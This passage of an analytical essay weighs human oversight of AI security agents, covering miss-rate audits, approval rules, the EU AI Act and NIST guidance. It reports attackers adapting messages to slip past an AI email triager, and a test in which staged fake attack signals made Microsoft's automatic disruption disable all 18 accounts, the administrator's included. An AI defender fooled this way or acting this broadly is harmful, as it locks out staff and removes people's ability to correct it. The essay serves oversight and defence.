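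Whether nine hours is too much depends on what the missed email would have done. The employee who reported it was already suspicious, so she may not have clicked on anything. But her colleagues may have received the same message, and if the company tells her the email is harmless, she may go back and open the attachment. Microsoft is probably right that analysts have better things to do for most reported emails, but nine hours would be justified for a message sent to the finance department or to somebody with administrator rights.

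A company could therefore choose which closed alerts to review based on who received the email. The trial didn't test this, and Bono compares only reviewing all closed alerts with reviewing none.

### Attackers choose the cases

An accuracy rate measured on last month's emails reflects what attackers sent that month, and attackers can change what they send. They will send more of whichever kind of message gets through, even if they don't know why it works. They also have good reason to experiment when an AI defender is widely sold, since a message that gets past it at one company may get past it at many others.

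The fall from 80 to 50 percent in the table is invented to illustrate this effect. The fall also makes a benign verdict less reliable. In the original example, 4 of the 80 closed alerts are attacks, or 5 percent. If the agent flags only 10 of the 20 attacks, 10 of the 86 closed alerts are attacks, or about 12 percent. Under the trial's scoring, an analyst needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.75 before contradicting a benign verdict. She would now need a ratio of only 1.9, but nobody tells her this, so she keeps requiring the stronger evidence.

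Independent reviewers are less exposed because their judgement doesn't depend on the agent's record, so the share caught in the table falls only from 87 to 86 percent. But attackers can also choose messages that fool people. If the emails that get past the agent also fool half of the independent reviewers, the share caught drops from 86 to 69 percent. An invoice from a real supplier's hijacked account might fool both, because neither the agent nor the analyst would find anything wrong with the sender's address.

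Attackers can also try to provoke a defender into acting. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports on a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Enriquez built a test network with 18 simulated users and staged activity that looked like an attack across several accounts. Microsoft's attack disruption disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could get into the network's central account system. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. The test shows that the 99 percent precision in normal use may not hold when somebody deliberately produces false signs of an attack. Because it used one small network, it doesn't show how often this would work against a company that had configured the feature carefully.

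### What a random sample can find

Independently reviewing a tenth of the closed alerts catches very few extra attacks, raising the share caught from 70 to 72 percent in the table. The review is mainly useful for measuring the agent's miss rate, because it can show that the rate has changed.

Suppose a manager sends 200 closed alerts for independent review. If 5 percent are attacks and reviewers recognise 83 percent of those, they will find about eight. If the agent has deteriorated to the 50 percent in the example, they will find about 19, a difference large enough to notice. The review would take one analyst about eight hours. In addition, a more experienced colleague would have to check the false alarms, more than 60 at the trial's rate, before anyone could trust the count.

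The method works less well when attacks are rare. If one closed alert in 1,000 is an attack, a sample of 200 has only about an 18 percent chance of containing any. Finding nothing still puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true share of attacks among closed alerts is m, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

(1 − m)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 percent gives m ≈ 3/n. So if reviewers find no attacks in a sample of 300 closed alerts, the manager can be fairly confident that attacks make up less than about 1 percent of all closed alerts. If reviewers recognise only 83 percent of attacks, the limit rises to 1.2 percent. With 100,000 closed alerts a year, that could still mean up to 1,200 missed attacks.

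Reviewers must also judge the sample without knowing the agent's verdicts. A reviewer whose queue contains only closed alerts knows the verdict on every one, even if the screen doesn't show it, so the manager would have to mix in some flagged alerts with their labels removed.

### Approving containment

The trial measured verdicts on emails, not actions such as isolating a laptop, but its rates can still be used to see what approval would have to achieve. Let p be the share of containment requests that are justified, C the cost of a wrong containment and L the loss that a right one prevents. Reviewers reject a share r of the wrong requests and a share w of the right ones, and waiting for them adds an average loss D to each real attack. Requiring approval is better than acting at once if

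(1 − p) · r · C > p · (w · L + D)

In the trial, analysts rejected 46 percent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts that were wrong and 12 percent of those that were right, so r = 0.46 and w = 0.12. If waiting does no harm (D = 0) and 80 percent of requests are justified, approval is worthwhile once C is slightly greater than L. If 99 percent are justified, it is worthwhile only when a wrong containment does about 26 times as much harm as a right one prevents. Any harm from waiting raises that figure.

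Wrongly isolating an office laptop interrupts somebody's work for a morning, which seems unlikely to be 26 times worse than an intrusion. Wrongly isolating a server that runs a hospital's records could be that much worse, especially if the attack is minor. The right rule therefore depends mainly on which machine the software asks to isolate. Analysts who know that 99 percent of requests are right would probably reject fewer requests, both right and wrong, and it isn't clear which kind of rejection would fall more.

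### The case for human approval

The best argument for human approval is that people have information the software lacks. Banstola and colleagues studied a university SOC where analysts knew that students often set up the network tunnels that the assistant flagged as suspicious. A person may also know that a server is about to run payroll, or that a strange login belongs to a travelling director. Adding all such facts to the software's instructions would be a large job, and some of them change daily.

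People can also make different mistakes from the software, which is why two imperfect judgements in the table catch more together than either does alone. This matters most for actions that nobody can reverse, such as wiping a disk.

Critics reply that human approval, as companies usually arrange it, wastes much of the advantage of having a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the software's. The reviewer sees the software's verdict before she forms her own, so her mistakes start to resemble its mistakes. She may also have little to add. An analyst asked in the middle of the night to approve isolating one of 10,000 laptops probably doesn't know whose it is or what it is doing. Supporters of approval can accept both points and ask for independent review of fewer, more important decisions, but that is a different policy from requiring a person to approve every action.

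### The case for speed

Supporters of autonomy argue that attacks now move faster than people can respond. CrowdStrike reports that the fastest criminal intruder it saw in 2025 took 27 seconds to get from the first compromised machine to another, an interval known as breakout time. Curt Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for letting AI find and fix threats at machine speed. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (November 2026) makes a similar case, arguing that attackers have AI agents too.

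Microsoft describes an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file, and Microsoft's software detected suspicious activity at 09:23:20. It decided to isolate the computer at 09:25:02 and had finished by 09:25:28, 128 seconds after detection. No analyst had to act, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. If the software had needed an analyst's approval and getting it had taken ten minutes, the attacker would have had about 12 minutes instead of two.

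Vendors choose which cases to publish, and nobody can know what the attacker would have done with the extra time. The 27 seconds is the fastest case, not a typical one. An attacker that fast would have been more than a minute and a half ahead of Microsoft's software at QNET, and Google's agent by default waits five minutes after an alert before it starts investigating. Automation improves the chances of stopping fast attackers, but it isn't always quick enough.

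The need for speed is a reason to let software contain threats automatically, but not to let it close alerts. An attacker who is stealing files gains from every minute that a laptop stays connected, whereas leaving a harmless alert open until the afternoon only makes the queue longer. The argument for letting software close alerts therefore has to rest on a shortage of analysts.

That argument is quite strong. Microsoft reports that security teams never investigate 42 percent of alerts because they lack the capacity. If a team ignored 42 percent of its reported emails at random and caught 82 percent of the attacks among the rest, it would catch 48 percent overall. The agent in the example catches 80 percent on its own. It is often fair to compare an AI defender with leaving the alert unread rather than with a careful analyst.

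The same shortage affects the supervision of AI agents in general. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon run thousands of agents, and that experts don't always recommend having a person approve the agents' actions. But a team that lacks time to investigate its alerts probably also lacks time to audit the ones an agent closed. Such a team would benefit most from the agent, but would also take the longest to notice if the agent stopped working.

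### Bounded autonomy

Bounded autonomy lets software act alone within limits people set beforehand. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. A task's level depends on its complexity, its risk and how much the team trusts the AI to do it. The paper illustrates the scheme with a language-model assistant in a simulated network.

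One weakness of tying autonomy to trust is that trust in a tool that closes alerts can grow for a long time without anyone checking whether it is deserved. A measured miss rate would be a better basis for moving a task to a higher level of autonomy, and the scheme could use one if the team collects the data.

Another way to set the limit is to allow only actions that staff can reverse. This is roughly how Microsoft justifies automatic containment, and it is the most attractive version of the idea. Isolating a device by mistake disrupts work for a few hours, while missing an attack may disrupt it for months. The analyst can also investigate calmly once the device is off the network.

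Whether the people affected will notice a mistake by security software matters at least as much as whether they can undo it, because a wrong action gets reversed only if somebody finds out about it. An employee whose laptop has lost its connection will call the help desk within minutes. Closing an alert is one of the easiest actions in a SOC to reverse, since an analyst can reopen it with a few clicks, but when software closes a real attack as harmless, nobody calls to report it. Ease of reversal is therefore not enough reason to let software close any alert on its own.

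People overseeing AI defenders also have to understand what they notice. CSO Online describes a 2025 incident that Enriquez witnessed. An employee typed her password into a fraudulent website, and within minutes Microsoft's software had disabled her account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise their own defences had done this, so they took it for an attacker spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. The containment worked, and nothing irreversible happened, but it set off an emergency that the attack alone might not have caused.

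Finally, somebody must still be able to reverse the software's action. In Enriquez's test network, the software had disabled the administrator's account along with the others. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular users, devices and addresses, but recommends doing so sparingly. An emergency administrator account would be an obvious candidate, though attackers would also most like that account to be exempt. Small security teams have the least time to tune automatic containment, but Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, told CSO Online that it matters most for organisations with such teams and that it needs careful tuning.

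### Loss of skill

A reviewer who seldom investigates may become worse at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to leave people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice.

Some evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors' patients or workload may also have changed, so the AI may not have caused all of the drop.

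Nobody seems to have run a similar study in a SOC. The phishing trial may be relevant if Bono is right that daily practice explains the better results of the least experienced analysts. An agent that closes 80 percent of those emails would take away most of that practice. Analysts would also see fewer harmless emails, and one who rarely sees an ordinary email from the payroll company may find it harder to recognise a fake.

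Losing triage skills is a problem because companies count on people to take over if the agent fails or an attacker finds a way around it. Not every lost skill matters this much. Few analysts can still do by hand what their log search tools do, and hardly anybody minds. Independently reviewing a sample of the agent's cases would give analysts some regular practice and also measure the agent's performance, although an hour or two a week may not be enough to train a beginner.

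### Who takes the blame

An approval step also determines who is responsible when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who nominally control an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

An analyst who approves containment requests is in this position if she has two minutes for each and can see only what the software has gathered. The log will show that she clicked "approve", but not whether she could have known better. CrowdStrike presents its record of who authorised each action as a benefit to customers, which it is, because investigators need to know what happened. But it can also make an analyst look responsible for a decision that her manager effectively made by choosing the settings.

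One argument against letting the software act alone is that it may be hard to hold anybody responsible, and people who will never have to answer for a system have less reason to check it. A company can avoid both problems by holding whoever sets the limits of the software's autonomy responsible for mistakes it makes within them, and holding analysts responsible only for cases they had the time and evidence to judge. The company has to write these responsibilities into people's jobs, because product settings can't assign them.

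### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal class that covers uses such as recruitment and parts of critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, detect problems, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely too much on it. Overseers must also be able to override the output and stop the system.

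The evidence so far suggests that awareness is a weak remedy for over-reliance. The students in Skitka's study and the analysts in Bono's all knew that their tools made mistakes, and many still followed wrong advice. A provider could meet the awareness requirement by adding a paragraph to the manual, with very little effect on how people use the tool.

Legal scholars have made related criticisms. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, and so doesn't deal properly with design and context as causes of the bias. For an AI defender, the context would include things the analyst's employer decides, such as how many alerts she must clear in an hour and whether she sees the AI's verdict before forming her own.

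*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but it is harder to confirm that anyone would press it at the right moment. Planting known errors, as Bono did, would test this directly. The inspector would then need a standard for judging the result, and the Act doesn't say whether catching 54 percent of errors counts as effective.

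The Act comes closest to requiring independent review in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people have separately verified it. The Act has no similar rule for a security system's verdict about an email or a laptop.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

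### Whether recital 55 exempts AI defenders

Most AI defenders will probably never fall under Article 14. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a "safety component" in running critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies. But according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components.

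The European Commission reads the recital in the same way. Its online service desk lists an AI system that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks as an example of a system that is out of scope. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald reaches the same conclusion from the Commission's draft guidelines.

The exemption has limits. A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but it isn't binding. The word "solely" also narrows the exemption. The Commission's example only monitors a network. A product that can also shut down pumps or turbines to prevent physical damage would have a second purpose, so the exemption might not cover it.

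The amended definition of a safety component makes a system's intended purpose more important. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. How a vendor describes its product can therefore affect the product's legal status. But the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers components whose failure endangers health and safety, whatever their purpose. An AI defender that wrongly isolates a water plant's controls could arguably pose such a danger. Recital 55 still points towards exempting it, and the courts may eventually have to decide.

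The recital also covers only critical infrastructure, so a security tool could be high-risk for another reason. The Act separately lists AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which might include software that looks for staff stealing data. Security tools in connected devices might also be high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that a Commission document classified AI-based cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. That document appears to predate the amended definition, so the classification may no longer hold.

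An ordinary triage agent for reported emails is very unlikely to be high-risk under any of these headings. A company that buys one has no duty under Article 14 to check whether its reviewers catch mistakes, but it can use the article as a list of things to ask the vendor.

### Official guidance

Governments have also published voluntary guidance. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations define, assess and document how people oversee their AI systems. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of people working with generative AI. In December 2025 the agency published a preliminary draft of a *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the use of AI for defence separately.

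The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several allies gave more detailed advice on industrial systems in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They hold people responsible for safety and warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The advice suits a power station, where a wrong shutdown can be dangerous and staff may have time to think. It is less clear how a company should apply it to a laptop that is sending files to an attacker.

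NIST's framework and its generative AI profile let each organisation decide how well its reviewers must perform. A SOC could therefore follow both, with documented roles, a written oversight process and training on automation bias, and still not know how many attacks its AI defender closes as harmless.
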